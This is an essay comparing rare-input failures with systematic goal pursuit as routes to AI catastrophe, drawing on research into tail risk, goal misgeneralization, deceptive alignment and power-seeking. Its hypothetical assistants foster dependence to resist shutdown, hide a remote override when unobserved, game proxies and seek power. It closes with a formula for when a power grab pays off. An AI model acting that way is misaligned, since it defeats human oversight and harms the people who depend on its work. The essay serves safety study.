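# Rare-input failures and systematic goal pursuit as sources of AI catastrophe

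## What the dispute is about

People who think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe disagree about how it would happen. Some picture a rare accident, in which a system that behaves well almost everywhere does something terrible in response to an unusual input. Others picture a system that competently pursues the wrong goal, so that its ordinary operation causes the harm. The disagreement matters because it affects what engineers should work on. They can address the first kind of failure by finding the unusual inputs and correcting the system's responses to them, but that work would leave the danger in place if the system is pursuing the wrong goal.

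*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a note from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, illustrates the difference with a hypothetical AI engineering assistant. An engineer types in a project description, and the assistant proposes a design. The assistant is powerful and useful for all sorts of projects, but it must never propose a design that leads to large-scale harm, such as a doomsday device.

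The Center calls a behaviour catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world. This includes destroying all life on Earth but not a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. In *Learning with catastrophes*, Christiano (2016) had used almost the same definition, an event so bad that nobody will accept it even once, but his example was a self-driving car that speeds through a residential area and hits a pedestrian. People can therefore agree that a catastrophe must not happen even once and still disagree about which events are bad enough to count.

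There could be two versions of the assistant. The brittle one produces good designs for all but a handful of strange requests. One such request switches from metric to imperial units halfway through a badly translated specification, and the assistant proposes a storage tank that will burst. Another describes a chemical plant at a much higher altitude than any in the training examples, and the assistant proposes a vent that will leak poisonous gas over a town. These errors are unrelated and don't advance any goal.

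In the steering version, the assistant acquired a goal during training that its makers did not intend, which is to keep whatever people build dependent on it. It does not make the blunders of the other version. When a water utility asks for a pumping station, the assistant designs a good one, but the controls need a live connection to the assistant. It designs a sound backup power system for a hospital with the same feature. Each proposal includes a defensible reason for the connection, and a reviewer who read only that proposal would approve it. After several thousand such projects, switching off the assistant would also cut off the water supply.

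### Training, averages and unusual inputs

Nobody writes the assistant's rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually train such systems. They feed a neural network, a layered web of simple calculating units, an enormous number of examples. When the network makes a mistake, a training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between units to improve the output. Developers then refine the model further, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The assistant's examples might be textbooks and drawings, and its rewards might be reviewers' scores for its designs. Training produces a very large set of numbers, and even the developers often cannot explain why those numbers produce a particular output.

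An input distribution is the mix of situations a system meets, together with how often each one occurs. Training, testing and deployment each have their own. For example, requests about footbridges might make up 5% of training requests but 1% of requests from paying customers. Anyone who calls an input "on-distribution", meaning ordinary, therefore needs to say which distribution they mean.

Training mostly raises the average score on the training distribution, and that average can be excellent even if the system fails catastrophically on rare inputs. Suppose reviewers score designs from 0 to 1, and the brittle assistant proposes a catastrophic design on one request in ten million. That failure lowers the average score by at most one ten-millionth, so a trivial improvement to footbridges would outweigh it. A team that tests 10,000 requests from the same mix has about a one in a thousand chance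 of seeing the failure. If customers then send ten million requests, the chance that at least one gets the catastrophic design is about 63 percent.

For this reason researchers keep two quantities apart. Christiano measures a learning system by its probability of catastrophic failure and, separately, by its total reward assuming no such failure. The Alignment Research Center gives the first quantity a formula. Write M(x) for the design that the assistant M proposes for request x, C for a detector that returns 1 when a design is catastrophic, and D for an input distribution. The tail risk is then the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x comes from D. (Running the detector on every design before anyone builds it would be the obvious remedy. The Center assumes that this costs too much, though developers can still use the detector during training.)

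The 63 percent figure also rests on the generous assumption that customers send the same mix of requests as the testers did. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system meets in training or testing and those it meets in use. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that this is dangerous because two models can perform equally well on the training data and still behave differently on new data. Which of the two a developer ends up with depends on the model's built-in leanings and on accidents such as the random numbers it started from. Good performance in training therefore only partly determines how a model will behave on new inputs. A shift can also change how often a known weakness matters. For example, if the assistant's makers sign up a mining company in the Andes, requests about the high-altitude plant will no longer be rare.

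### Three mechanisms

The steering assistant needs a special explanation, unlike the brittle assistant, which breaks in complicated ways as other complicated machines do. The literature offers three ideas to explain the steering assistant, and writers often confuse them with one another.

A misgeneralized goal is one that fits the training data but differs from the intended goal, and that guides competent behaviour when inputs change. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a model that learns to judge computer code from perfectly accurate labels. The model might learn to predict whether the code is correct, or to predict what a human engineer would say about it. These predictions differ only on code that the engineer misjudges. Similarly, the goals "propose safe designs" and "propose designs that reviewers pass" can produce identical scores throughout training.

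Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's illustration: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." In an influential 2012 statement of the claim, the philosopher Nick Bostrom also infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue such means. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes this inference because an agent can have a use for something and still care too much about other things to pursue it.

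Deceptive alignment is when a system with unintended goals behaves well during training and testing so that it can pursue those goals later. The term comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. In a companion post, they describe how a system might come to model the objective its trainers use and learn that scoring poorly on it leads to modification.

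Goal misgeneralization, deceptive alignment and instrumental convergence can be linked, but they need not occur together. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, describes a misgeneralized goal as the source of the motive for deceptive alignment, and treats deception itself as a convergent means. The steering assistant has a misgeneralized goal, and its tendency to foster dependence looks like instrumental convergence. Yet it has deceived nobody so far, since the live connections are shown in the drawings for anyone to read.

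### Three questions that the dispute merges

Much of the argument about "rare failures" versus "wrong goals" goes astray because three separate questions hide inside it.

One question is how often failures occur, which is measured by counting them over some distribution of inputs. A failure that occurs once in ten million test requests might occur every week in use.

Another question is whether the failures serve a common end. *Goal Misgeneralization* says that a model that breaks down or acts at random in a new setting has failed to generalize, but its goal has not misgeneralized, because it no longer competently pursues any goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) attributes a similar distinction to Christiano, who in 2018 called incompetent failures benign and competent ones malign. "Benign" describes the system's aim rather than the damage, since a burst tank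 can kill people whichever kind of failure caused it.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether very capable models will fail by systematically pursuing unintended goals or by being "a hot mess", and they measure how much of a model's error is consistent across repeated attempts. Consistent error is useful evidence of a goal, but it does not prove one. If an AI assistant understates wind loads on every tower because its training data included an outdated table, the error is consistent but serves no goal. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) draws a similar distinction for deception, between misleading output that arises from statistical regularities in training and misleading output that a system produces because deception helps it reach some outcome.

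A better test of whether a system is pursuing a goal is to block the behaviour and watch what replaces it. Correcting the wind table eliminates the low wind loads, but if live connections are forbidden, the steering assistant may begin to propose pumps whose maintenance schedule only it can calculate. Reaching the same result by a different means is strong evidence that the system is pursuing that result as a goal.

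The remaining question is whether chance or the system itself determines when failures occur. The brittle assistant fails when an odd request happens to arrive, although a hostile user can also look for such requests and so choose the timing. A deceptively aligned assistant would fail when failure serves its goals, for instance when a design will be built and no test is under way. Test results are then a poor guide to behavior in use, because the failure depends on the conditions that distinguish use from testing. However, a system with a plan could still leave the timing to chance. The Alignment Research Center notes that a deceptive system could act catastrophically with a constant small probability, low enough to get through training without incident and high enough that a catastrophe becomes likely over a longer deployment.

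Crossing the first two questions gives four cases. In the table, "random" failures serve no common end and "systematic" ones do.

| | Random | Systematic |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | A specification with mixed units leads to a tank that bursts. | The assistant designs honestly for years, then hides a remote override in the one power-grid project large enough to matter. |
| Frequent | One design in twenty contains an arithmetic slip, sometimes too strong and sometimes too weak. | Most designs include a needless live connection to the assistant. |

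People forget the upper right cell, where failures are both rare and systematic. A failure can be both because "rare" describes how many failures there are and "systematic" describes what they are for. An accountant who embezzles once in thirty years, on the day the auditor is ill, fails rarely but deliberately. Someone who talks about tail risk is therefore not necessarily arguing that the danger comes from random accidents. The Alignment Research Center devotes nearly all of its note to tail risk, and it lists deceptive alignment among the central dangers that better estimates of that risk could reduce.

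The Center also argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for a system to stumble into at random, which is a reason to think the worst rare failures will tend to be systematic. This seems right for some catastrophes and wrong for others. One wrong number can burst a tank, but to build a working doomsday device a system would have to get a great many things right. How much harm random failures can do therefore depends on what people have connected the system to, and on whether a single bad output there is enough to cause enormous damage.

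### What turns on the answer

Suppose the assistant is the brittle version. Its makers can hire a red team to search for inputs that make it fail, then train it on those inputs (adversarial training). They can make it more robust, so that it asks for clarification when a specification is garbled. They can also add anomaly detection, which flags inputs or internal activity unlike those seen before, and send the flagged cases to a human engineer. The one-in-ten-million failure may escape all of these measures, but each weak point the makers fix removes some of the risk, and the assistant does nothing to create new ones.

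The same programme does much less against the steering version. The requests in that version are ordinary, and so is each of the assistant's proposals when reviewed on its own. A detector trained on the assistant's past work would have learned that live connections are normal. Reviewers who notice the pattern can penalise it, but an assistant that keeps its goal can pursue it by other means. On this view, its makers have to get the goal right, or at least find out what it is.

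Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) defend a strong form of that view in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, arguing that pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to end in catastrophe once capabilities are advanced enough. They concede that most known cases of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a flawed objective but produces an undesirable result, have been harmless, and that developers can typically repair the objective. The disagreement is partly about whether today's repairable cases are representative of how more capable systems will behave.

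Hägele and colleagues lean the other way in their forecast, expecting failures that resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They still conclude that work on reward hacking and badly specified goals becomes relatively more important. They worry that capable models will get better at pursuing whatever objective their training sets, so a mistake in that objective could come to account for most of the remaining error. A researcher who doubts that models will develop stable goals of their own can therefore still have good reason to check the goals that people give them.

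The hidden override in the power grid is the hardest case for everyone. It is a rare event, so a sufficiently thorough search might find the request that triggers it. The makers could then train the assistant until it answered that request with an honest design. They would still have to decide whether they had changed the assistant's goal or only taught it that this request was a bad time to act on that goal. They could not tell from the design, because it would be honest in either case.

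## Rare-input failures and the case for reducing vulnerability

The makers of the brittle assistant can fix a bad design once they find the request that produces it. To decide whether the assistant is safe enough to sell, they also need to know its tail risk, the risk that remains in the requests they have not found.

### What tail risk measures

Tail risk is the probability that an input x drawn from D is catastrophic, meaning that the detector C flags the model M's output on x (C(M(x)) = 1). Because tail risk depends on D and C as well as M, it is not a fixed property of the model, as the number of connections in its network is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes this point about measured harm rates in general: a new scoring rule or way of choosing prompts changes the rate even if the model stays the same.

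The assistant's tail risk can depend heavily on the choice of D. The Alignment Research Center suggests thinking of a red team as a distribution too, because whatever process the team uses to write requests will, with some probability, produce one that leads to catastrophe. The tail risk is probably much higher for the red team's requests than for customers' requests. Hilton (2025) says in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the Center's work, that the main reason to care about tiny probabilities is that they can rise a lot when the distribution shifts.

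The choice of C also matters. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports failure rates under three definitions. The strictest counts only harmful answers, a broader one adds any failure to refuse, and the broadest adds gibberish. A more basic problem for catastrophes is that nobody yet knows how to build a reliable C. The Center's default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI system examine each proposal, with extra time and permission to question the stronger system. Any catastrophic designs that the weaker system can never recognise would add nothing to the measured tail risk, however often the assistant proposes them.

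Many models also give different answers to the same request, so Hilton treats the model's random choices as part of the input. A request that produces a safe design 999 times in a thousand then adds a thousandth of its probability to the tail risk, and a tester who tries it once will probably miss the problem.

### Learning with catastrophes

Christiano's 2016 proposal sets a stricter standard that does not depend on a choice of D. A learner works through a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript of what the learner saw and did and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, a judge can label any transcript as catastrophic or not, including transcripts of made-up situations. In real use, the learner has no access to the judge, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as failure. The goal is to earn about as much reward as the best of the policies in some class that never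 make a catastrophic decision.

For this to be possible, at least one policy must avoid catastrophe whatever happens in the world. Christiano therefore wants the judge to label a transcript catastrophic only if the learner made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible. If the judge looked only at outcomes, a sufficiently hostile world could produce a catastrophe no matter what the learner did. Under this rule, the leaking vent at high altitude counts against the assistant, but it would not if the engineer had described a planet with different chemistry.

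With unlimited access to the judge, developers could solve the problem by running the learner in every possible environment before each real episode. Whenever they found a catastrophic transcript, they would add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and start again. Christiano argues that this process must end, because a competent learner needs only a limited number of corrections to learn the best catastrophe-free policy. In practice, the search is impossible because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 strings of 100 words.

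Adversarial training replaces the full search with an opponent that plays the part of the environment. The opponent earns +1 when it provokes a catastrophe and −1 when it does not. Each catastrophe is added to the learner's training data. Once the opponent has lost a fixed number of games in a row, the learner goes on to a real episode. The hope is that if a skilled opponent cannot provoke a catastrophe, the real world will not either. Christiano saw serious problems with this approach and did not think it could work on its own. He also noted that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a human judge, so the judge would have to be a team of humans and AI systems more competent than the learner.

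The full search avoided the statistical question of how much anyone can conclude from a run of tests without a failure, but that question returns when an opponent tries only some of the possible inputs.

### What a million clean tests show

Suppose the assistant fails catastrophically on one request in a hundred million, and its makers test it on a million requests from the same mix that customers will send. They have about a 1% chance of seeing at least one failure. If customers then send ten billion requests, about a hundred of those requests will produce a catastrophic design. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* calculates the expected number of failures in the same way, by multiplying the number of queries by the probability of failure on each.

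| Failure rate per request | Chance that a million tests show a failure | Expected failures in ten billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 100 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% | 10 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.01% | 1 |

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, describes models that receive billions of queries a day. At that rate, a model reaches ten billion uses in ten days at most. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives two separate reasons why testing misses failures. Users may send different kinds of inputs from those the testers tried, and they may send far more inputs.

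The makers know that a million tests produced no failures, but they don't know the true failure rate. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^1,000,000. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives p ≈ 3/1,000,000, so with 95% confidence the rate is no more than about three per million. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983), and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces the underlying method to Clopper and Pearson (1934).

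A rate of three per million would mean 30,000 catastrophic designs in ten billion uses. This is the highest rate the tests could not rule out, and the true rate might be zero. But ruling out such failures by testing is impractical. To be 95% confident of less than one expected failure in ten billion uses, the makers would need to run thirty billion tests without a failure, three times the number of uses.

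Even a million clean tests are only weak evidence that an assistant has no rare flaw. Kaur measures the strength of such evidence by asking how much more likely a result is if the system is dangerous than if it is safe. Someone who thinks the assistant is equally likely to have the one-in-a-hundred-million flaw or no flaw at all should lower their probability of the flaw from 50% to about 49.75% after a million clean tests. More common harms require far fewer tests. If the harm rate is 1%, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of wrongly passing the model below 5%, and AdvBench, a public set of harmful prompts, has 520. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. She concludes that they are good for detecting frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

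All of this assumes that the tests are independent. If the million requests are a thousand requests repeated with small changes of wording, the bound may be closer to three per thousand than three per million. It also assumes that the testers would notice a failure. Doctors have the same problem with side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which recommends the rule of three, advises reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from a count of zero.

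A skilled red team can do better than random testing. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, a procedure draws harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones. If the procedure fails to draw harmful output from a model, that is as strong a sign that the model is acceptable as about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary benchmark, assuming dangerous models produce harmful output on one prompt in a thousand and acceptable models at half that rate. This comparison depends on knowing the two percentages, which are hard to measure for catastrophic behaviour because there are few dangerous models to test the procedure on. Other researchers, including Wu and Hilton in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), try to estimate the probability of failures that random sampling would not find.

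### The risk equation and the nines

Since the makers cannot test away the last failures, they have a reason to make those failures less harmful. Hazard analysis, the branch of engineering that deals with dangerous plants and vehicles, has a vocabulary for this, and Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, apply it to AI. Their equation is

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability.

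*AI risk* (2024), an article in *Philosophy & Technology*, borrows three components of risk from the study of disasters: hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A hazard is a source of danger, exposure is the extent of contact with it, and vulnerability is susceptibility to its effects. A chemical company can reduce the hazard by switching to less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building the plant far from towns, and vulnerability by giving the workers protective clothing.

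Hendrycks and Mazeika call the equation notional and say that the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". The three quantities have no units, so nobody can use the equation to calculate that halving vulnerability halves the risk. *Risk Decomposition*, from the online textbook AI Safety Book, starts closer to arithmetic, multiplying the probability of a crash by its severity, and then adds exposure and vulnerability as a finer breakdown. The Alignment Research Center's definition of tail risk corresponds only to the probability, because the detector C returns 1 for both a burst tank that kills ten people and a doomsday device, if its designers chose to count both.

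An extended version of the equation divides by the ability to cope with the harm afterwards. Hendrycks and Mazeika say this ability may be zero if people lose control of a strong AI system, which would make the risk unlimited.

Reliability can be measured in nines. If an event goes well with probability p, it has −log10(1 − p) nines of reliability, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. An assistant that fails catastrophically once in a hundred million requests has eight nines, but it would still cause about a hundred catastrophes in ten billion requests. It would need twelve nines to reduce the chance of even one catastrophe in those ten billion requests to 1%.

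This measure is useful because it counts partial progress. If the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects, is a constant 1%, civilisation lasts a hundred years on average. Adding one more nine cuts the chance to 0.1% and raises the average to a thousand years. Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that each extra nine is very valuable even if perfect safety is unattainable. They describe the assumption of a constant rate as simplistic. It is reasonable for failures caused by strange requests that turn up at random, but much less so for a system that waits until it can act successfully, because its record before then would look perfect.

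The two researchers also use the equation to divide up safety research. Robustness, which helps systems withstand unusual or hostile conditions, reduces vulnerability. Monitoring identifies dangers early and so reduces exposure. Alignment makes the systems less hazardous. Systemic safety, their term for measures such as better institutions and defences against cyberattack, can reduce all three.

Under this scheme, a wrong goal is a hazard. Hendrycks and Mazeika list power-seeking tendencies, dishonesty and hazardous goals as problems for alignment research. They also define a threat as a hazard "with intent to exploit a vulnerability", and the assistant that hides an override in the power grid fits this definition well. Someone who objects that robustness leaves a wrong goal in place is therefore repeating Hendrycks and Mazeika's own distinction between hazards and vulnerabilities.

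### Whose vulnerability?

The word "vulnerability" causes confusion here because different things can be vulnerable. In the chemical plant, the workers were vulnerable. In *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, a talk to other researchers, Hendrycks (2023) describes robustness in terms of reducing vulnerabilities "inside of models". A post he co-wrote for the series *Pragmatic AI Safety* is more explicit and limits robustness to hazards from outside the model.

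The ambiguity does little harm in the case of the brittle assistant, because each reading suggests a measure that helps. If the hazard is a garbled specification, the assistant is vulnerable, and its makers can train it on garbled specifications. If the hazard is poisonous gas from a badly designed vent, the town is vulnerable, and it can install gas alarms.

The advice to reduce vulnerability works much better against wrong goals when applied to the town than when applied to the model. The steering assistant's goal comes from inside the model, so making the assistant more robust to odd requests does not address the danger and might only make it foster dependence more reliably. But if every pumping station has manual controls that work without the assistant, people can switch it off and keep their water, whatever its reasons for wanting the connection.

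### How robustness might help against wrong goals

Hendrycks thinks that work on robustness does bear on misaligned systems, but in a less obvious way. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a research agenda he wrote with Carlini and two other colleagues for the wider machine-learning community, mostly left its connections to existential risk implicit. He spelled them out in issue 167 of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research.

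The most direct one concerns proxy gaming, also called reward hacking. Developers cannot write down everything they want, so they collect human comparisons between outputs and train a second neural network, the proxy, to predict which output people would prefer. They then train the main model to score highly on the proxy. As training continues, the model's score can keep rising while the quality of its work falls, because the model has learned to produce outputs that the proxy overrates. In effect, these outputs exploit weaknesses in the proxy, just as a hostile user's inputs exploit weaknesses in a chatbot.

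Researchers can study the process by replacing human opinion with a better judge. In a set-up Hendrycks describes in his talk, the better judge makes the comparisons, the proxy learns from them, and the main model trains against the proxy. The researchers then see where the proxy's scores for the main model diverge from the better judge's. Hendrycks and Mazeika hope that if gaming the proxy becomes hard enough, the main model will learn to do what the developers wanted instead. For the engineering assistant, that would mean a scoring network that gives needless live connections lower scores from the start of training. An assistant that never scores higher by adding them is less likely to acquire the goal of dependence.

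This is a good argument for robust judges, and it shows how reducing a vulnerability can also reduce a hazard. The argument applies to goals that training is still forming, but robust judges offer much less protection against a goal that a system already has and is hiding.

Hendrycks's account of rare events connects the two pictures of catastrophe more closely. The 2021 agenda cites the 2010 "Flash Crash", when automated trading systems overreacted to odd market conditions and briefly wiped out about a trillion dollars of stock value. It also describes competent errors, such as a digital assistant correctly using a credit card to book a flight to the wrong city. In the newsletter, Hendrycks warns that powerful agents that become unreliable in novel situations could start "heavily optimizing the wrong thing". On that account, an unusual input triggers the failure, and the agent's competent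 pursuit of the wrong thing causes the damage. Testing the agent in such situations beforehand might prevent this.

He calls anomaly detection indispensable for catching proxy gaming, malicious users and deceptive systems. Detectors would miss the steering assistant, whose live connections have always looked normal, but they have a better chance against a system that changes. One such change would be a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave. However, in 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues reported that detectors for large-scale images could not reliably flag random noise as unusual if they had not seen it before. The *Pragmatic AI Safety* post also considers the objection that an alarm is useless if it goes off after the system has become unstoppable, and replies that detectors need to give substantial lead time.

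Hendrycks's last link is through backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training. A face-recognition lock might work perfectly except that it opens for anyone who wears a particular piece of jewellery. This is a rare-input failure that serves the attacker's purpose. Hendrycks regards backdoors as a small-scale version of the treacherous turn, and argues that researchers who cannot find the ones people plant are unlikely to find any that a clever system might hide. In the post he co-wrote, he concedes that a model's own hidden behaviour might look quite different from the planted kind.

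### Can anyone fix a long tail?

A possible problem for all of this work is that there are too many rare failures. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an online essay, argues this with the example of a fire insurance company that takes in $2.5 million a month. About once a year it sees $5 million in claims, about once a decade $25 million, and in general around N million dollars every N^1.5 months. The essay says that the company's expected profit is negative infinity. The company then learns from each fire and prevents others like it, until it has eliminated 95% of fires. Its expected profit is still negative infinity, because the problem was always the rarest and largest fires, and there are now fewer warnings.

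The moral depends on how common large fires are, and these numbers do not support it on their most natural reading. If a month with at least N million dollars of claims occurs once every N^1.5 months, the average monthly cost is about $3 million, and months with claims above $25 million account for only a fifth of it. Eliminating the smaller fires would turn a modest loss into a healthy profit. If large fires were more common, with N^1.1 in place of N^1.5, months above $25 million would account for more than 70% of the cost. The average becomes infinite only when the exponent is 1 or less. Commenters on the essay pointed out that an insurer's liability is limited. The author agreed that losses usually have a ceiling, but made an exception for existential risks.

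The essay's other argument does not depend on infinite losses. Its example is a self-driving car with 100 subsystems, where failures arise when any six interact in a new way. The essay's estimate is 100^6, or a trillion, places for problems to occur, though the number is about 1.2 billion if the order of the six makes no difference. Engineers who fixed a thousand problems every day for a century would get through about 3% of even the smaller number. For the brittle assistant, then, the value of fixing flaws depends heavily on how many contribute to its one-in-a-hundred-million failure rate. If ten flaws contribute equally, fixing nine removes 90% of the risk, but if a billion do, the red team could work for years without making a noticeable difference.

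One commenter argued that a large number of possible failures does not make them likely, and that real self-driving cars fail in simpler ways, such as mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one. But the 2021 agenda points to the variety of stop signs, which can be tilted, half hidden, printed on a shirt, or held upside down by a traffic officer, and notes that petabytes of driving data had not made cars reliable in such cases. A neural network does have an advantage over the insurance company, because training it on one failure can also correct similar ones. The essay assumes that a patch fixes only the problem it was meant for, and researchers would have to measure how far that is true of large models.

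Hendrycks's approach allows a different reply, since little of it consists of patching flaws one by one. In his 2023 talk he argues for several partial solutions rather than a single airtight one, a strategy safety engineers call defence in depth. Suppose the assistant's makers add four layers of protection, and each stops 90% of the catastrophic designs that reach it. One in ten thousand gets through, so a failure rate of one in a hundred million falls to one in a trillion. The makers thus reach the twelve nines of reliability that ten billion uses required, without having to list a billion flaws.

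The calculation works only if the layers fail independently. If one catastrophic design in a hundred looks ordinary to every layer, the rate cannot fall below one in ten billion, no matter how many similar layers the makers add. They should therefore prefer layers that work in different ways. Among the design principles that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend are giving a system only the permissions it needs, and building in fail-safes. These protect people even when every detector has missed the problem. A pressure valve that opens by itself will save a badly designed tank whether the cause was a mix-up of units or something nobody has thought of. It also puts a ceiling on the loss, as the limit on liability does for the insurer. (Whether layers keep their value against a system that plans around them is a separate matter.)

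In the discussion below the essay, its author offered Knight Capital as a warning. Knight was the largest high-frequency trader in American shares until August 2012, when a faulty software deployment sent unintended orders to the real market. Staff fixed the problem in about 45 minutes, but by then the company was ruined. The author blamed a change that the company's tests did not cover. One rare mistake can thus ruin even a firm that tests thoroughly, if nothing limits the losses.

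A commenter who accepted much of this still doubted that such mistakes could end humanity. The commenter thought AI systems would probably make dumb errors, some of which might kill people, but that it is very hard to cause an existential catastrophe by accident. A system would have to be trying to cause one and be good at handling unfamiliar situations, and a system that good would cope with most of the long tail. The essay's author replied that a system can become excellent at predicting the world without coming to share human goals, and the commenter agreed that this was plausible. If they are right, more capable systems will make fewer ordinary mistakes, and the remaining risk will depend on what those systems are trying to do.

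## Systematic goal pursuit and instrumental convergence

If the steering assistant is trying to keep people dependent on it, its designs should depart from what its makers wanted in a consistent direction. These departures should persist when an engineer rewords the request or runs it again, because the aim does not depend on the wording. They should also become more effective as the assistant becomes more capable, since a better designer can find connections that are harder to remove and justifications that are harder to fault.

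The brittle assistant's mistakes fit none of these predictions. If the engineer rewrites the garbled specification in metric units, the tank holds. A more capable assistant would probably notice the mix-up on its own.

### A goal or a bias?

A fixed bias is harder to tell from a goal. The assistant with the outdated wind table understates every load, however the engineer phrases the request. But a more capable assistant with the same table would be no better at making towers weak. It would calculate the same wrong load, or it would notice that newer measurements disagree and correct the table. (Growth with capability is not a perfect test. An assistant with a habit of flattering engineers will flatter them more convincingly as its prose improves, and a habit needs no plan.)

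Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, uses planning to distinguish systematic goal pursuit from other behaviour. A planner uses a model of the world to predict the results of its actions, then picks actions whose results score well on its objectives. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, does this, but a thermostat keeping a room at a set temperature does not, and neither does someone who snatches a hand away from a hot stove. A system can be a planner without containing an explicit formula for its objective or maximising anything, so long as treating it as a planner gives good predictions. A language model that writes a business plan on request may not qualify, because it may not have chosen the words to achieve any result.

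Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned if it is unintended and comes from a problem with the system's objectives. Misaligned behaviour is typically competent, like the failures Christiano called malign. Carlsmith compares it to an employee stealing from the company, rather than giving a bad presentation.

A system can competently pursue the wrong objective without threatening human control. Carlsmith imagines a system that should supply electricity to two towns but, during certain storms, supplies only one. This could do a lot of harm, but the system is not trying to acquire more computing power or stop engineers from replacing it, so they can find the fault and fix it. The example also shows that a wrong objective can be present all year but cause trouble only in unusual weather.

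### From a wrong aim to seeking power

Instrumental convergence explains why an AI system with the wrong aim might end up in a struggle over control. For a particular system, the argument assumes that the system plans, that it has an unintended long-term aim, that power would serve that aim, and that it has an opportunity to gain power. If any of these premises is false, the system may still do harm, but there is much less reason to expect it to seek power.

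Planning matters because a system can seek power as a means only if it can foresee how power would help it. Carlsmith therefore adds a condition he calls strategic awareness. The system must be able to predict, about as well as people can, what would happen if it had more computing power or if someone tried to switch it off, and it must use those predictions in its plans. AlphaGo fails this condition because it models only the game of Go.

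He expects developers to build strategically aware planners mainly because they would be useful for jobs such as running experiments or companies. He is wary of saying that those jobs require such planners, since people have often guessed wrong about which human abilities a machine will need for a task. Splitting a job between simpler programs might not avoid the issue. A company could have one program propose business plans, another predict earnings and a third check that the plans are legal. Together they would pursue long-term earnings, even though no single program did.

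The aim has to be long-term because power takes time to acquire and use. An assistant that cares only about its score on the current design gains nothing from a water utility's dependence next year. Rohin Shah, first author on *Goal Misgeneralization*, leads work on the safety and alignment of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, and he doubts that training produces long-term aims by default. In an interview with Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in December 2025, Shah said that developers would run reinforcement learning on tasks lasting perhaps a week or a month at most. A system that learned to cheat on such tasks would most likely learn to get a high score by the end of the week, which doesn't require taking over the world. Shah accepts that short-term cheating might generalise to long-term scheming, and objects only to treating that as the default prediction.

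Carlsmith thinks short-term aims would help, but he sees a commercial obstacle because people will want systems that can pursue their long-term projects.

The premise that power would serve the aim is close to true by definition, since power is whatever helps agents get what they want. Following Bostrom, Carlsmith lists self-preservation, protecting one's current goals, thinking better, developing technology and acquiring resources. He gives a rudimentary example from an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both teams learned to take control of the objects. The hiders even locked up ramps they had no direct use for, because the seekers could use them to get past the hiders' defences. This is only weak evidence about planners,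 because the environment was very simple, it is unclear how much planning the agents did, and the researchers were not trying to discourage them from taking control of objects.

A planner could in principle pursue a wrong aim without ever considering how to gain power. Training might encourage this, since developers will penalise any power-seeking they observe. Carlsmith says this would be great news but calls it "a delicate dance", because the planner would have to understand power well enough to do its job, yet ignore it whenever it would help. Similarly, most people rarely consider murder, but they lose little by ignoring it because it would seldom get them what they want.

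The remaining premise concerns opportunity. Critics point out that many intelligent people have little interest in power. Carlsmith replies that this depends on how much effort it takes to get. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

He is sympathetic to the whole argument, but he says it is one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead. Someone might show that a system plans in a loose sense and then predict its behaviour as if it planned in a much stricter sense.

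### How often an opportunity is worth taking

How often the assistant seeks power depends largely on its opportunities to do so, because these vary from one request to the next while its ability to plan, its aim and the usefulness of power stay roughly the same.

Suppose that an attempt to gain power succeeds with probability p. The assistant gains G if it succeeds and loses L if someone catches it. The attempt is worth making when

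pG > (1 − p)L, or equivalently p > L / (G + L).

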